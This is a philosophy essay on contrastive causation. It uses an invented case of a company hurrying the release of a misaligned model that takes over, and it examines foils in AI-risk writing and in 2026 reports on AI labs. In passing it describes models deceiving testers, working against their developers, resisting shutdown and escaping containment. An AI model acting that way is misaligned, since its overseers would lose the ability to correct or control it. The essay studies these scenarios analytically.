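Specifying the alternative does not help when the cause covers several possibilities. Suppose the researchers also record which patients survive the trial without any serious medical problems, including side effects. The chance of this is 0.2 with a placebo, 0.3 with a moderate dose and 0.1 with a strong dose. The placebo is the only alternative to taking the drug, but whether taking the drug makes this outcome more likely still depends on how common each dose is. It does if moderate doses are more common than strong ones, and does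 not if they are less common.

Hitchcock's solution is to treat the dose as a variable and focus on the function that gives the chance of recovery for each dose, instead of asking whether taking the drug is good or bad overall. Claims such as "a moderate dose helps, compared with a placebo" give useful but partial information about this function, while a claim about taking the drug in whatever dose gives almost none.

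Hitchcock supports this with an argument about decisions. A doctor choosing a dose needs to know the chance of recovery at each dose, along with the side effects and the cost. She does not need to know which dose is the neutral state, or what the patient would otherwise have received.

### Contrasts on both sides of a causal claim

The drug example is about alternatives to the cause, as is the case of Susan, who was arrested for stealing a bike rather than buying one. Van Fraassen's question about why Adam ate the apple rather than another fruit has its contrast in the effect. Hitchcock's 1996 paper on the role of contrast treats the two together, using a notion from probability called screening off. A fact B screens off X from E if, once we know B, learning X makes no further difference to the probability of E:

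P(E | X ∧ B) = P(E | B)

People who cough are more likely than others to get lung cancer, but only because they are more likely to smoke. Once we know whether someone smokes, learning that they cough does not change our estimate of their cancer risk, so smoking screens off coughing from cancer.

Susan's case is similar. Once we know that she stole something from the well-guarded shop, learning that it was the bike makes an arrest no more likely. But if we know only that she either stole or bought the bike, learning that she stole it makes an arrest much more likely. So stealing the bike caused her arrest relative to buying it, but not relative to stealing a canoe.

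For contrasts in the effect, we take for granted that either the event or its foil happened, and ask whether the suspected factor changes the probability that it was the event. In the version that Sober quotes from a later paper of Hitchcock's, X is relevant to why E happened rather than A when

P(E | X ∧ (E ∨ A)) ≠ P(E | E ∨ A)

with the background facts held fixed. Adam's hunger fails this test when the foil is eating a pear, because it made neither fruit more likely than the other.

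In *Explanation and determination*, Gijsbers (2011) explains why we can take this for granted. In an example of Lipton's, a man who prefers contemporary plays goes to see *Jumpers*. His preference doesn't explain why he went out that evening, but it does explain why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, because anyone asking that question lets us assume he went to one or the other. A question with a narrow foil is easier to answer because there is less to explain.

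In the takeover case, the test gives the same results as the difference condition. Competitive pressure passes and misalignment fails when the foil is a staged release of the same model. The results are reversed when the foil is an equally hurried release of an aligned model.

Sober's first objection to the test is that it doesn't distinguish factors that made the event more likely from factors that made it less likely. If we know that one of two things happened, anything that changes the probability of one must also change the probability of the other, so both kinds of factor pass. Suppose the company's safety team wrote a memo against hurrying, which made a staged release more likely, but the managers hurried anyway. The memo passes the test, but nobody would say that the company hurried because of it. Sober concludes that a factor can be relevant to a contrast without explaining it. The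 test is therefore better at ruling factors out than at picking an explanation from those that remain.

Sober also objects that a contrast need not exhaust the options. We can ask why Willie Sutton robbed banks rather than sweet shops without assuming that he could have robbed nothing else, and the right answer may depend on what else he could have robbed. Likewise, someone who asks why the company hurried rather than releasing the model in stages need not think those were its only choices.

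### Putting numbers on the takeover

We can adapt the drug example to AI releases by replacing the certainties of the base case with probabilities. We invented all the figures to make the arithmetic clear.

Suppose the company could release its misaligned model in three ways. A hurried release, with a little testing and a few weak safeguards, has a 0.40 chance of ending in a takeover. A staged release has a 0.10 chance, because the testers might still miss the fault. A release with no safeguards has a 0.90 chance.

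Did hurrying raise the risk? Compared with a staged release, it raised it from 0.10 to 0.40. But "not hurried" also covers the release with no safeguards. If the two alternatives are equally likely, the chance of a takeover without a hurried release is

(0.10 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.50

which is higher than 0.40, so hurrying seems to have lowered the risk.

As with the drug, the answer depends on the mix of alternatives. Let s be the probability of a staged release and n the probability of a release with no safeguards. Hurrying raises the risk only if

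0.40 > (0.10s + 0.90n) / (s + n)

which simplifies to

0.30s > 0.50n, or s/n > 5/3

Hurrying therefore counts as raising the risk only if a staged release is more than five-thirds as likely as a release with no safeguards. Perversely, the more likely the company was to do something even more reckless, the better its hurried release looks, although the release itself is just as dangerous.

A fourth option is for the company to delay the release until the model is aligned. The chance of a takeover is then 0.02. It is not zero because, for example, the company might wrongly believe it had fixed the model.

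| Release | Chance of takeover | Difference from a hurried release |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0.90 | 0.50 higher |
| Hurried | 0.40 | None |
| Staged | 0.10 | 0.30 lower |
| Delayed until aligned | 0.02 | 0.38 lower |

If the three alternatives to hurrying are equally likely, the average is now

(0.90 + 0.10 + 0.02) / 3 = 0.34

which is lower than 0.40. Adding an option to the list has turned hurrying from something that seems to lower the risk into something that seems to raise it.

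Whether a staged release raises or lowers the risk also depends on the alternative. It lowers the risk from 0.40 to 0.10 compared with hurrying, but raises it from 0.02 to 0.10 compared with delay. If a takeover followed a staged release, one person could say that it happened despite the company's caution, and another that it happened because the company would not wait. Both would be right, just as the golfer's ball went in because of the slice and also despite it.

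Like the doctor, a manager choosing among the four releases needs the chances in the table and the costs of each option. The average for "not hurrying" would not help, because the manager can't choose an average.

Once we use chances, we must also ask whether a hurried release can explain the takeover at all, since even after it, a takeover was less likely than not. Hitchcock (1999) argues in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism* that it would be inconsistent to accept explanations of chance outcomes but deny that anyone can explain why one chance outcome happened rather than another.

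Sober agrees that such explanations exist, but holds that a factor can explain why E happened rather than A only if it made E more likely than A. Suppose someone draws a green ball at random from an urn in which 20 percent of the balls are green and the rest are red. On Sober's view, the contents of the urn explain why the ball was green rather than purple, but not why it was green rather than red.

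By this standard, a hurried release does not explain why there was a takeover rather than no takeover, because a takeover had a 0.40 chance and no takeover had a 0.60 chance. It could still explain why there was a takeover rather than some less likely outcome, such as the testers finding the fault in time, if the hurried release gave them only a 0.15 chance of doing so.

Hurrying made a takeover four times as likely as it would have been with a staged release. Sober's limit may be right for explanations, but someone who wants to prevent takeovers needs to know about that increase, whether or not the final chance is above one half.

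### All of the alternatives or none

The philosopher Robert Northcott has proposed that when a contrast covers several possibilities, causation is well defined only if all the alternatives to the cause lead to the foil or none of them does. Suppose that a new defence minister wins a billion-dollar budget. If every other candidate for the job would have got less, the appointment caused the budget to be higher than it would otherwise have been. If none would have got less, the appointment didn't cause this. If some would have got less and others would not, we can't say whether it did until we know which candidates we are comparing the minister with.

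Northcott mostly considers cases without chance, so we can start with the original base case, in which a hurried release makes a takeover certain. We then add a release with no safeguards, which also makes a takeover certain. "Not hurried" now fails the condition, because it covers both this release and a staged release, which prevents the takeover. The claim that hurrying rather than not hurrying caused the takeover therefore has no definite truth value. It is true if "not hurried" means only a staged release or a delay until the model is aligned, since both prevent the takeover, and false if it means only a release with no safeguards.

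One natural way to extend the condition to chances is to require that either all the alternatives carry a lower risk than hurrying or none does. We can then tell whether hurrying raised the risk without knowing how likely each alternative was. A staged release has a risk of 0.10 and a delay has a risk of 0.02, so any average of the two lies between those figures, below the 0.40 risk of hurrying. Hurrying therefore raised the risk whichever alternative the company would have chosen. We don't know the exact increase, but it is between 0.30 and 0.38.

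The condition is less strict about the foil. "No takeover" covers many outcomes, such as the testers finding the fault or the company never releasing the model. Northcott requires each alternative to the cause to lead to one of the outcomes that the foil covers, but not every one of those outcomes has to follow from an alternative. A vague foil is therefore less of a problem than a vague alternative to the cause. It may make too many things count as causes, as "no takeover" did earlier, but the claim can still have a truth value.

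A single far-fetched alternative can make a whole group of alternatives fail. We can always imagine a slow release that would have been worse than a hurried one, perhaps because criminals steal the model while the company is still testing it. If such possibilities count, hardly any ordinary causal claim has a truth value. Northcott relies on context to decide which alternatives count. Most speakers would leave this one out without thinking, but they may not all leave out the same ones.

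Hitchcock's account is less strict and allows us to compare hurrying with a mixed group of alternatives, but we learn little from doing so. If the risk of a hurried release is below the average for the alternatives, we can conclude only that hurrying was not the most dangerous option. On both accounts, the practical advice is to divide the group and compare hurrying with each alternative separately.

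### Three meanings of "cautious deployment"

People who blame racing often compare what happened with a cautious deployment. They are right to compare two outcomes, but "a cautious deployment" could mean at least three different things.

It could mean a staged release of the same model. It could also mean token caution, where the company publishes a safety report and sets up a review board that can't stop the release, but does no extra testing and adds no safeguards. Or it could mean a delay until the model is aligned.

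| Meaning | Is the release still hurried? | Is the model still misaligned? | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | No | Yes | 0.10 |
| Token caution | Yes, in every way that matters | Yes | 0.40 |
| Delay until aligned | No | No | 0.02 |

Taken together, these kinds of caution fail Northcott's condition, because two of them lower the risk and token caution does not change it. The claim "The takeover happened because the company was not cautious" therefore has no definite truth value until the speaker says which kind of caution they mean.

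If they mean a staged release, the question selects racing, as it did earlier.

Token caution counts as caution here, though that might seem unfair, because people often judge how careful a company is by what it publishes. A critic who wishes the company had behaved like its more cautious-looking rivals may be asking only for token caution. Competitive pressure might explain why the company did not bother with the report and the review board. But it would not explain the takeover when the contrast is with token caution, because the risk would have been just as high with the report and the board in place.

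If the speaker means a delay until the model is aligned, racing is no longer the whole answer, because this alternative removes both the racing and the misalignment, as did the earlier foil of a staged release of an aligned model. In the base case, waiting would not have been enough to align the model, because the company would also have had to find the fault and know how to fix it.

Someone who blames racing could reply that competition stopped the company from waiting, so racing explains both differences. This might be true in a real case, but it also assumes that without rivals the company would have kept working on the model until it was aligned, and that the work would have succeeded. If so, competition caused the released model's misalignment as well as the hurry, which the base case rules out. If nobody knows how to align the model, a company that waits until it is aligned will never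 release it, so it is misleading to call this "cautious deployment".

Dividing up the reduction in risk doesn't settle the matter either. The risk falls by 0.38, from 0.40 to 0.02. If we slow the release first, the risk falls by 0.30, and aligning the model then removes another 0.08, which makes racing seem mostly to blame. But suppose a hurried release of an aligned model has a 0.05 chance of ending in a takeover (another invented figure). If we align the model first, the risk falls by 0.35, and slowing the release then removes another 0.03, which makes misalignment seem mostly to blame. Neither order is more correct, so these figures give us no reason to blame one factor more than the other.

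## The contrasts in published accounts of AI catastrophe

People who write about AI catastrophe rarely state a foil explicitly with "rather than". A reader can often infer the foil from the change they recommend or from how they define a type of risk. Some texts have several foils, and a few have none.

### From accidents and misuse to structure

In the late 2010s, most analysts divided the risks from AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which a person uses it to do harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain. They proposed adding a structural perspective, to examine the incentives and competition surrounding the technology.

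They explained the difference using what they called "implicit policy counterfactuals", which are alternatives to the cause, like the placebo in Hitchcock's drug trial. Someone worried about misuse imagines a malicious person with other motives or less access, and someone worried about accidents imagines a more careful engineer. Either change to a single agent could greatly reduce the chance of harm. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations such a change would leave the risk about the same. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

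One of their examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

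The disabled brake explains why the car hit the victim rather than stopping, and the pressure explains why the engineers disabled the brake rather than leaving it on. The disabled brake corresponds to the hurried release in the base case, and the pressure to competition.

However, the crash doesn't fit the structural assumption very well, since one engineer could have prevented it by leaving the brake enabled. Zwetsloot and Dafoe could reply that another engineer under the same pressure would have disabled it. So "a change in one agent's behaviour" could mean either that the same agent acts differently or that a different agent is put in the same position.

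Two later essays on how AI might go wrong point to different causes. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) tells two stories. In one, AI systems get better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society towards what they care about. In the other, systems that seek influence spread through the economy and eventually escape human control. Christiano presents both as what might happen if nobody learns to build AI systems that try to do what people want. The foil is a world of aligned systems, so misalignment is the cause, although the stories also involve plenty of competition.

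Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes "robust agent-agnostic processes", which continue no matter who carries out each step, because others take over from anyone who drops out. In Critch's main story, companies automate their management and production until the automated economy uses up resources that people need to survive. The foil is a world in which the companies and their regulators coordinate, so under this contrast the cause is competition.

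Christiano and Critch select different causes, but that alone doesn't mean they contradict each other. They would disagree about the facts if one thought that aligning every system would prevent the catastrophe in Critch's story and the other thought it would not.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues list AI races as a separate source of risk, alongside malicious use, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The list has no foil, and the takeover in the base case would belong under both races and rogue AIs, with no reason given to prefer one. They also describe all four sources as proximate causes, which doesn't suit the base case, because competition there acts only through the hurry it creates.

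Other writers have since refined the idea of structural risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* equates one version of it with Critch's processes. It also warns that a category of risks with "especially important" structural causes would have vague boundaries. That seems right, since a company's incentives help cause nearly every harm that involves the company.

### Two definitions at Google DeepMind

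Dafoe also co-wrote *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. The paper replaces the two old headings with four: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

They define misalignment as cases in which the AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that nobody could have averted just by changing one person's behaviour, aligning one system or improving its safety controls.

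The second definition reverses the but-for test by covering harms that no single change of these kinds would have prevented. The first depends on whether the system knew what it was doing, not on what would have prevented the harm. "Knew" is meant broadly and includes anything present in the model or its training. If a model jokes about death to someone at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, Shah and colleagues count the harm as a mistake.

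By these definitions, the takeover in the base case counts as misalignment, since the model knowingly acts against its developers. It is not a structural harm, because changing that one model's alignment would have prevented it. But competitive pressure was still a but-for cause, so classifying the takeover as misalignment does not mean that misalignment contributed more than racing did.

If a rival is again about to release an equally dangerous model, no single change at the first company would prevent a takeover, so the harm becomes structural. It is still misalignment too, because whichever model takes over does so knowingly. Shah and colleagues allow for this overlap, since they do not treat their four areas as mutually exclusive. Even so, the takeover has gained a second label because of what another company was doing, although the first company's model and its hurry are unchanged.

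The same paper later describes structural risks differently, as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes extend over enough time for people, in principle, to counteract them. On this description, the takeover with two dangerous models is not structural, because the model that takes over intends to. Two readers who agree about everything that happened could therefore disagree about whether a race had produced a "structural" catastrophe, because they were using different definitions.

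The definition of misalignment doesn't mention prevention, but Shah and colleagues chose the category to group together harms that similar measures could address. Their two proposed defences are to train a model that has the right aims, and to limit the damage a misaligned model can do by monitoring it and restricting its access to other systems.

The first defence corresponds to the foil of an aligned model, and the second is close to the foil of a staged release of the same misaligned model. So the heading of misalignment covers two contrasts. If a company left out the monitoring because its rivals were close behind, racing would be the cause under the second contrast.

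Shah and colleagues leave race dynamics out of their plan because it is about technical measures. But they describe governance as "equally if not more important", and warn that restraint by some developers may achieve little if another races ahead.

The labels can also imply things about blame that their definitions don't. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, wrote that "accident" sounds like an accusation when a company has released a product, as with the Boeing 737 MAX. "Structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Neither implication follows from saying which change would have prevented the harm.

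### One vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to stating its foil, because it has two endings. In the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain has a model, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any human. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and the story splits when a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

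| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Is Agent-4 misaligned? | Yes | Yes |
| How far behind is DeepCent at the vote? | Two months | Two months |
| Committee's vote | 6–4 to continue | 6–4 to slow down |
| OpenBrain's next model | Agent-5, which Agent-4 designs to serve its own interests | Safer-1, which is misaligned but easy to monitor |
| Eventual outcome | AI kills all humans | Humans keep control |

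Agent-4's misalignment and the pressure from DeepCent are the same in both endings of "AI 2027", so by Lipton's difference condition, neither explains why the race ending happened rather than the slowdown. The Oversight Committee's vote does explain it, because the vote differs between the endings.

Competitive pressure does not explain why *AI 2027* reaches the ending called "race" rather than the other one. The ending is named for the choice to press on, and competitive pressure is an incentive to make that choice. The same pressure is compatible with either vote, whereas in the base case it settled what the company would do.

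To pick out competitive pressure as the cause, we need another foil, in which OpenBrain has no close rival. The story gives some reason to think the company would then have stopped. Before the vote, its leaders are interested in the safety team's proposal to shelve Agent-4, but they hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close. But there are other possible explanations for why the company continued. According to *AI 2027*'s own summary, the decision-makers would lose a lot of power by slowing down. In the race ending, the leaders are also "all-too-easily convinced" that a few quick fixes have worked.

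Neither ending shows what OpenBrain would have done without a rival. Nor does either show it pressing on with an aligned Agent-4, the foil that would select misalignment as the cause. AI 2027 nevertheless warns in its summary that AI systems might develop unintended goals and that an international race will lead to cutting corners on safety. Both warnings are reasonable, but comparing the two endings does not establish either.

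The race ending of "AI 2027" was written first. The slowdown ending came from asking what would most likely have left humans in control, starting from the same point. This resembles Lipton's backward reasoning from a foil. "AI 2027" says the slowdown ending is not a recommendation, although it considers slowing down the better choice.

The slowdown ending also differs from the race ending in more than the company's caution. OpenBrain brings in outside experts, gathers enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down, and trains Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and it is still misaligned, but its overseers can see what it is planning. By studying it, they learn how to train an aligned model, Safer-2, by January 2028. The contrast with the race ending is therefore a misaligned model under close supervision in October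 2027 and an aligned model three months later.

In the base case, the model's misalignment had nothing to do with the hurry. Here, the alignment of later models depends on the vote. Let V stand for a vote to continue, M4 for the misalignment of Agent-4, M5 for a successor that is misaligned with human interests, and T for takeover. A simplified version of the story is

M5 := M4 ∧ V

T := M5

One person might say that the decision to race caused the takeover, and another that a misaligned successor did. They would be naming different causes in the same sequence of events, and their disagreement would disappear once they said so. They would still disagree about the facts if only one of them thought the successor would have been just as misaligned after a vote to slow down.

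Alignment also leaves open whose wishes the model follows. In the slowdown ending, the aligned superintelligence obeys a small committee, which uses its power mostly for the good of the world. A worse committee could have used it to seize control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. Using "an aligned model" as the foil may therefore rule out a takeover by AI but not catastrophe in general.

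A note added to the scenario in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the forecast's single most likely year for AGI, and that the median estimates were somewhat later. This affects the forecast but not the contrast.

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) makes more relevant changes, giving OpenBrain two strong competitors only one month behind and reconsidering whether OpenBrain could simply shut Agent-4 down. If Agent-4 could successfully resist, or if a rival's model was just as dangerous, a vote to slow down might not have prevented a takeover. The decision not to slow down would then no longer explain why there was a takeover rather than a safe outcome.

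### The foil of not building it

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would kill everyone. Their title suggests that the foil is a world in which nobody builds it. If so, the cause is that somebody built it, whether or not they were racing.

The book's central claim, quoted in Lawfare's review, is more specific than the title. It concerns a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. These qualifications introduce another foil, in which someone builds a superintelligence with much better techniques and understanding. Compared with that case, the cause is the lack of a reliable way to align it. Ethics Unwrapped likewise traces the book's warning to the authors' belief that nobody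 knows how to ensure alignment. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes loss of control as the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI, which also leaves room for an exception.

Neither foil is a staged release. Yudkowsky and Soares apply their claim to any company or group, anywhere, which implies that a careful company using similar methods would do no better than a reckless one. On their view, racing cannot explain why there was a catastrophe rather than a safe outcome, just as it could not in the earlier variant of the base case where caution would not have worked.

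If fear of rivals was all that kept the companies from stopping, racing would still explain why somebody built a superintelligence rather than nobody. A reader of the book can therefore consistently think that racing was the reason there was a launch at all, while denying that it made the difference between a reckless launch and a careful one.

The disagreement between the book and the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is harder to remove. In that ending, researchers align a powerful model within about three months, with AI systems doing most of the work. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, such an attempt would almost certainly fail. The two sides might argue, partly over words, about whether Safer-2's new training method still counts as "remotely like current techniques". But whether people could make such a method work in time is a factual question, and they would still disagree about it after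 stating their foils.

Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that slightly different takeover stories support substantially different plans for research and policy. Yudkowsky and Soares propose strict monitoring of computer chips, which makes sense if the only safe option is for nobody to build superintelligence yet. Someone who thinks a staged release would work has more reason to spend money on testing and containment.

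### Disagreements among laboratory staff

By late 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were having a similar argument. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, reports that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. Another proposal was to keep future models for internal use.

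Each proposal implies a different alternative, and each would prevent a catastrophe only under certain conditions.

| Proposal | What would happen instead | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the problem, then release | The company releases a model it can control | Researchers can find a fix in time and confirm that it works |
| Keep the models internal | The company uses the same model but does not release it | The company can contain the model |
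| Stop training | The company does not build a stronger model | No other company builds an equally dangerous one |

People who think the problem is fixable and people who want training to stop may well disagree about the facts, since only the first group expects a solution. Naming a foil won't settle that disagreement. Or they might agree on the chance of success but disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which is a disagreement about values.

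The internal-use proposal assumes that release is the dangerous step. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and there is evidence for this. Her sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and unreleased models had already been responsible for an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The race ending of *AI 2027* also begins with a vote to keep using Agent-4 internally. In a case like that, asking why the company released the model rather than keeping it internal would miss the important decision, which was to keep using it.

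One researcher told Mills that models smarter than humans would be able to trick them. If a model can trick the company testing it, a staged release might not expose its misalignment, and slowing down would not be enough to prevent a takeover.

Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. This fits with the complaint that researchers have no technical solution. The profit motive may explain why a company releases a dangerous model rather than holding it back, and the lack of a solution explains why the model is dangerous rather than safe.

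According to Fortune (2026), a researcher named Marks said in September 2026 that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". The first statement concerns racing and the second misalignment, and both can be true. Jacob Coxon's warning in another Fortune report (2026) is harder to interpret. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The implied contrast could be with getting there more slowly or with not going there at all.

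Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because of possible critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic said that its own most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI was comparing a faster release of Astra with a slower one, while Anthropic was comparing a pause with continuing under safeguards. They could both have been right, since they were discussing different models. The companies would disagree if Anthropic thought that similar safeguards would have been enough for Astra, or if OpenAI thought that they were not enough for Anthropic's models.

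Stopping training would have the least effect if a competitor took the company's place. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes a similar replacement in a different setting. The US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's model Claude after a dispute with the company, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. This shows how quickly one supplier can replace another, but not that a competitor would have trained an equally dangerous model, since training takes much longer than signing a contract.

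Some people worry about replacement, so they compare the present race with a slowdown by everyone. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reported Anthropic's argument that without global coordination, companies and governments would have to make safety decisions under competitive and geopolitical pressure. The implied alternative is a world with such coordination, so the contrast picks out the lack of coordination as the cause, rather than one company's recklessness.

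A plan described in Axios' *First look: New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) makes its contrast explicit by calling for development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", under a verified agreement between the United States and China. Compared with that slower path, a catastrophe after one year of racing would count as the result of the race if the extra years would have prevented it. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would reply that the extra years would prevent a catastrophe only if researchers used them to learn how to align a superintelligence before anyone built one.

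## Whether the factor left out is still a cause

Someone who compares the takeover with a staged release, and so picks out racing as the cause, might go further and say that the race caused the takeover and misalignment did not. The first claim is easy to accept, but the second looks wrong because misalignment also passes the but-for test. Yet people often say things of this form. A detective may say that the drunk driver caused a crash and the bad road did not, while knowing that the crash would not have happened on a better road.

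Philosophers disagree about whether such denials can be true. Contextualists hold that the same causal sentence can be true in one conversation and false in another, even when the facts are the same. The speaker could therefore be right in a conversation about staged releases. Invariantists hold that the truth of a causal sentence does not depend on the conversation, although whether it is appropriate to say may. On their view, the speaker has said something false, but saying it may still usefully direct attention to the release.

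Both sides agree that people apply the phrase "the cause" according to their interests. They disagree about whether anyone can truthfully deny that misalignment was *a* cause.

### Schaffer's case for contextualism

On Schaffer's account, the denial can be true. If the speakers' foil is a staged release in which testers find the fault, "Misalignment caused the takeover" means that having a misaligned model rather than an aligned one caused a takeover rather than such a release. This is false, since misalignment failed Schaffer's test for that foil. The denial is therefore true, and so is the claim about the race.

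An invariantist can reply that misalignment is merely irrelevant to that conversation. The reply relies on Paul Grice's theory that people expect one another to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. Schaffer has three arguments against this reply.

Irrelevant truths don't sound false. Kierkegaard wrote of a madman who keeps repeating "Bang! The earth is round!" Listeners think the man is mad, but they don't think he is wrong about the earth. By contrast, suppose the tennis player John McEnroe becomes tense before a serve and serves awkwardly. "McEnroe's tension caused him to serve" sounds false, because he was going to serve anyway.

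Schaffer also points out that speakers assert the negations of the claims they reject. Forest rangers will say that the lightning caused the fire and the oxygen did not. If the claim about oxygen were true but merely irrelevant, denying it would be just as irrelevant and also false. No sane person would respond to the madman's true but irrelevant remark that the earth is round by denying it.

The remaining argument concerns suggestions that a speaker can cancel. A referee who praises only a philosopher's handwriting suggests that the philosopher is not very good, but can cancel the suggestion by adding "I don't mean that". But a ranger who says that oxygen caused the fire can't make the remark acceptable by adding that the lightning played a role too.

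The argument from denials applies directly to the sentence about misalignment, which has the same form as the rangers' sentence. The argument from cancelling applies less well. "Misalignment caused the takeover, though I don't mean that the race played no role" sounds natural, even in a discussion of release schedules, perhaps because a misaligned model is more striking to find than oxygen in a forest. Schaffer does not consider his arguments decisive and allows that an invariantist could dispute the examples or explain them better.

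### Where the two contrasts would come from

Schaffer's account works only if the conversation supplies two separate contrasts, an alternative to the cause and an alternative to the effect. He admits that he has no satisfactory theory of how it does this. Linguists already have reason to think that speakers keep track of the question under discussion. The possible answers to that question could provide one set of contrasts, but they may not provide two.

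The context of an inquiry may not provide any alternatives. In one of Schaffer's examples, a king eats some soup and dies, and people ask whether the two events are connected. They take both events for granted, so they are not considering what else he might have eaten or what else might have happened to him. People who asked only whether misalignment had anything to do with the takeover would also not be considering alternatives to either.

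Schaffer suggests that every causal claim might raise the double question "What happened, and why?" "What happened" would supply the foil, and "why" would supply the alternative to the cause. But he wants evidence for this beyond its usefulness to his theory, and he is not convinced that there is any.

The forest rangers take the oxygen for granted, so they aren't considering any alternative to it. This makes it unclear what "the oxygen caused the fire" would mean in their conversation, and therefore what they are denying. Schaffer acknowledges this problem but can't solve it. In the takeover case, we can at least state a false claim for the speaker to deny, as we did above. But that claim compares the misaligned model with an aligned one, and people arguing about release schedules may never have considered an aligned model.

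The verb "cause" also behaves differently from words whose meaning plainly depends on context. If Ann says "I'm thirsty", we have to change "I" to "she" when we report what she said. But if an engineer says that the bad road caused the crash, a detective interested only in the driver can report the remark without changing a word. Schaffer hopes contextualists can solve these problems, but he concludes that neither side yet has a decent account of how context affects causal claims.

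### One relevant alteration is enough

Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, agree with Schaffer that causes make a difference, but they don't let the conversation decide which differences count. On their view, "c causes e" is true, roughly, if two conditions hold:

1. c and e both occurred.
2. There is a relevant alteration of c, call it c*, such that if c* had occurred, something significantly different from e would have occurred.

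An alteration is an alternative to what happened. If an assassin puts 10 mg of poison in someone's coffee, the relevant alterations include 9 mg, 8 mg and so on, down to none. The complete absence of the event is always relevant, and so are slight changes in its timing or manner. Montminy and Russo add alternatives that some norm supports, such as a gardener watering the flowers.

The words "significantly different" exclude trivial influences. A distant planet's gravity very slightly changes the path of a rock that breaks a bottle, but the planet is not a cause of the breaking. The conditions are approximate and would need revision to handle cases such as preemption.

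In the base case, one relevant alteration of the model's misalignment is its absence. If the model had been aligned, the hurried release would have been harmless, which is significantly different from a takeover. "Misalignment caused the takeover" is therefore true in every conversation. By the same reasoning, competitive pressure is a cause. The electricity supply is also a cause, as it is on Lewis's theory.

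Because a single alteration is enough, the theory also gives an answer where Northcott's condition did not. Even if "not hurrying" covers both a staged release and a release with no safeguards, hurrying counts as a cause because the staged release would have prevented the takeover. This answer leaves out the fact that the release with no safeguards would have been no better than hurrying.

Montminy and Russo argue that contextualism goes wrong when speakers consider too few alternatives. Suppose the assassin used 5 mg of poison after thinking about using 10 mg, and either dose would have killed. People discussing the murder mention only these two doses, and one person wishes the victim had lived. On Schaffer's account, they could then truly say that putting 5 mg in the coffee was not a cause of the death. Montminy and Russo think nobody would be tempted to say this.

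Bebb and Beebee describe a similar case in which the denial sounds better. An assassin uses 25 mg when 20 mg would have been enough, regrets the waste, and thinks, "That dosage didn't cause Victim's death." The word "dosage" draws attention to the amount. Likewise, a manager comparing five rivals with four might say that having *five* rivals did not make the company hurry, without denying that competition did.

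### What stress and description add

Invariantists have to explain why such a choice of words, or a change of stress, can make a true causal claim sound false. "Socrates's drinking hemlock *at noon* caused his death" sounds false, because the hemlock would have killed him at any hour. Schaffer thinks the stress changes the contrast, and therefore whether the sentence is true.

Montminy and Russo reply that stress has the same effect in sentences that need no hidden contrast. "In the UK, driving on the right *at noon* is illegal" is true, but it too sounds false, because the speaker seems to imply that driving on the right is legal at other times. They conclude that stress can add a false suggestion to a true sentence, and that this is what happens in the sentence about Socrates.

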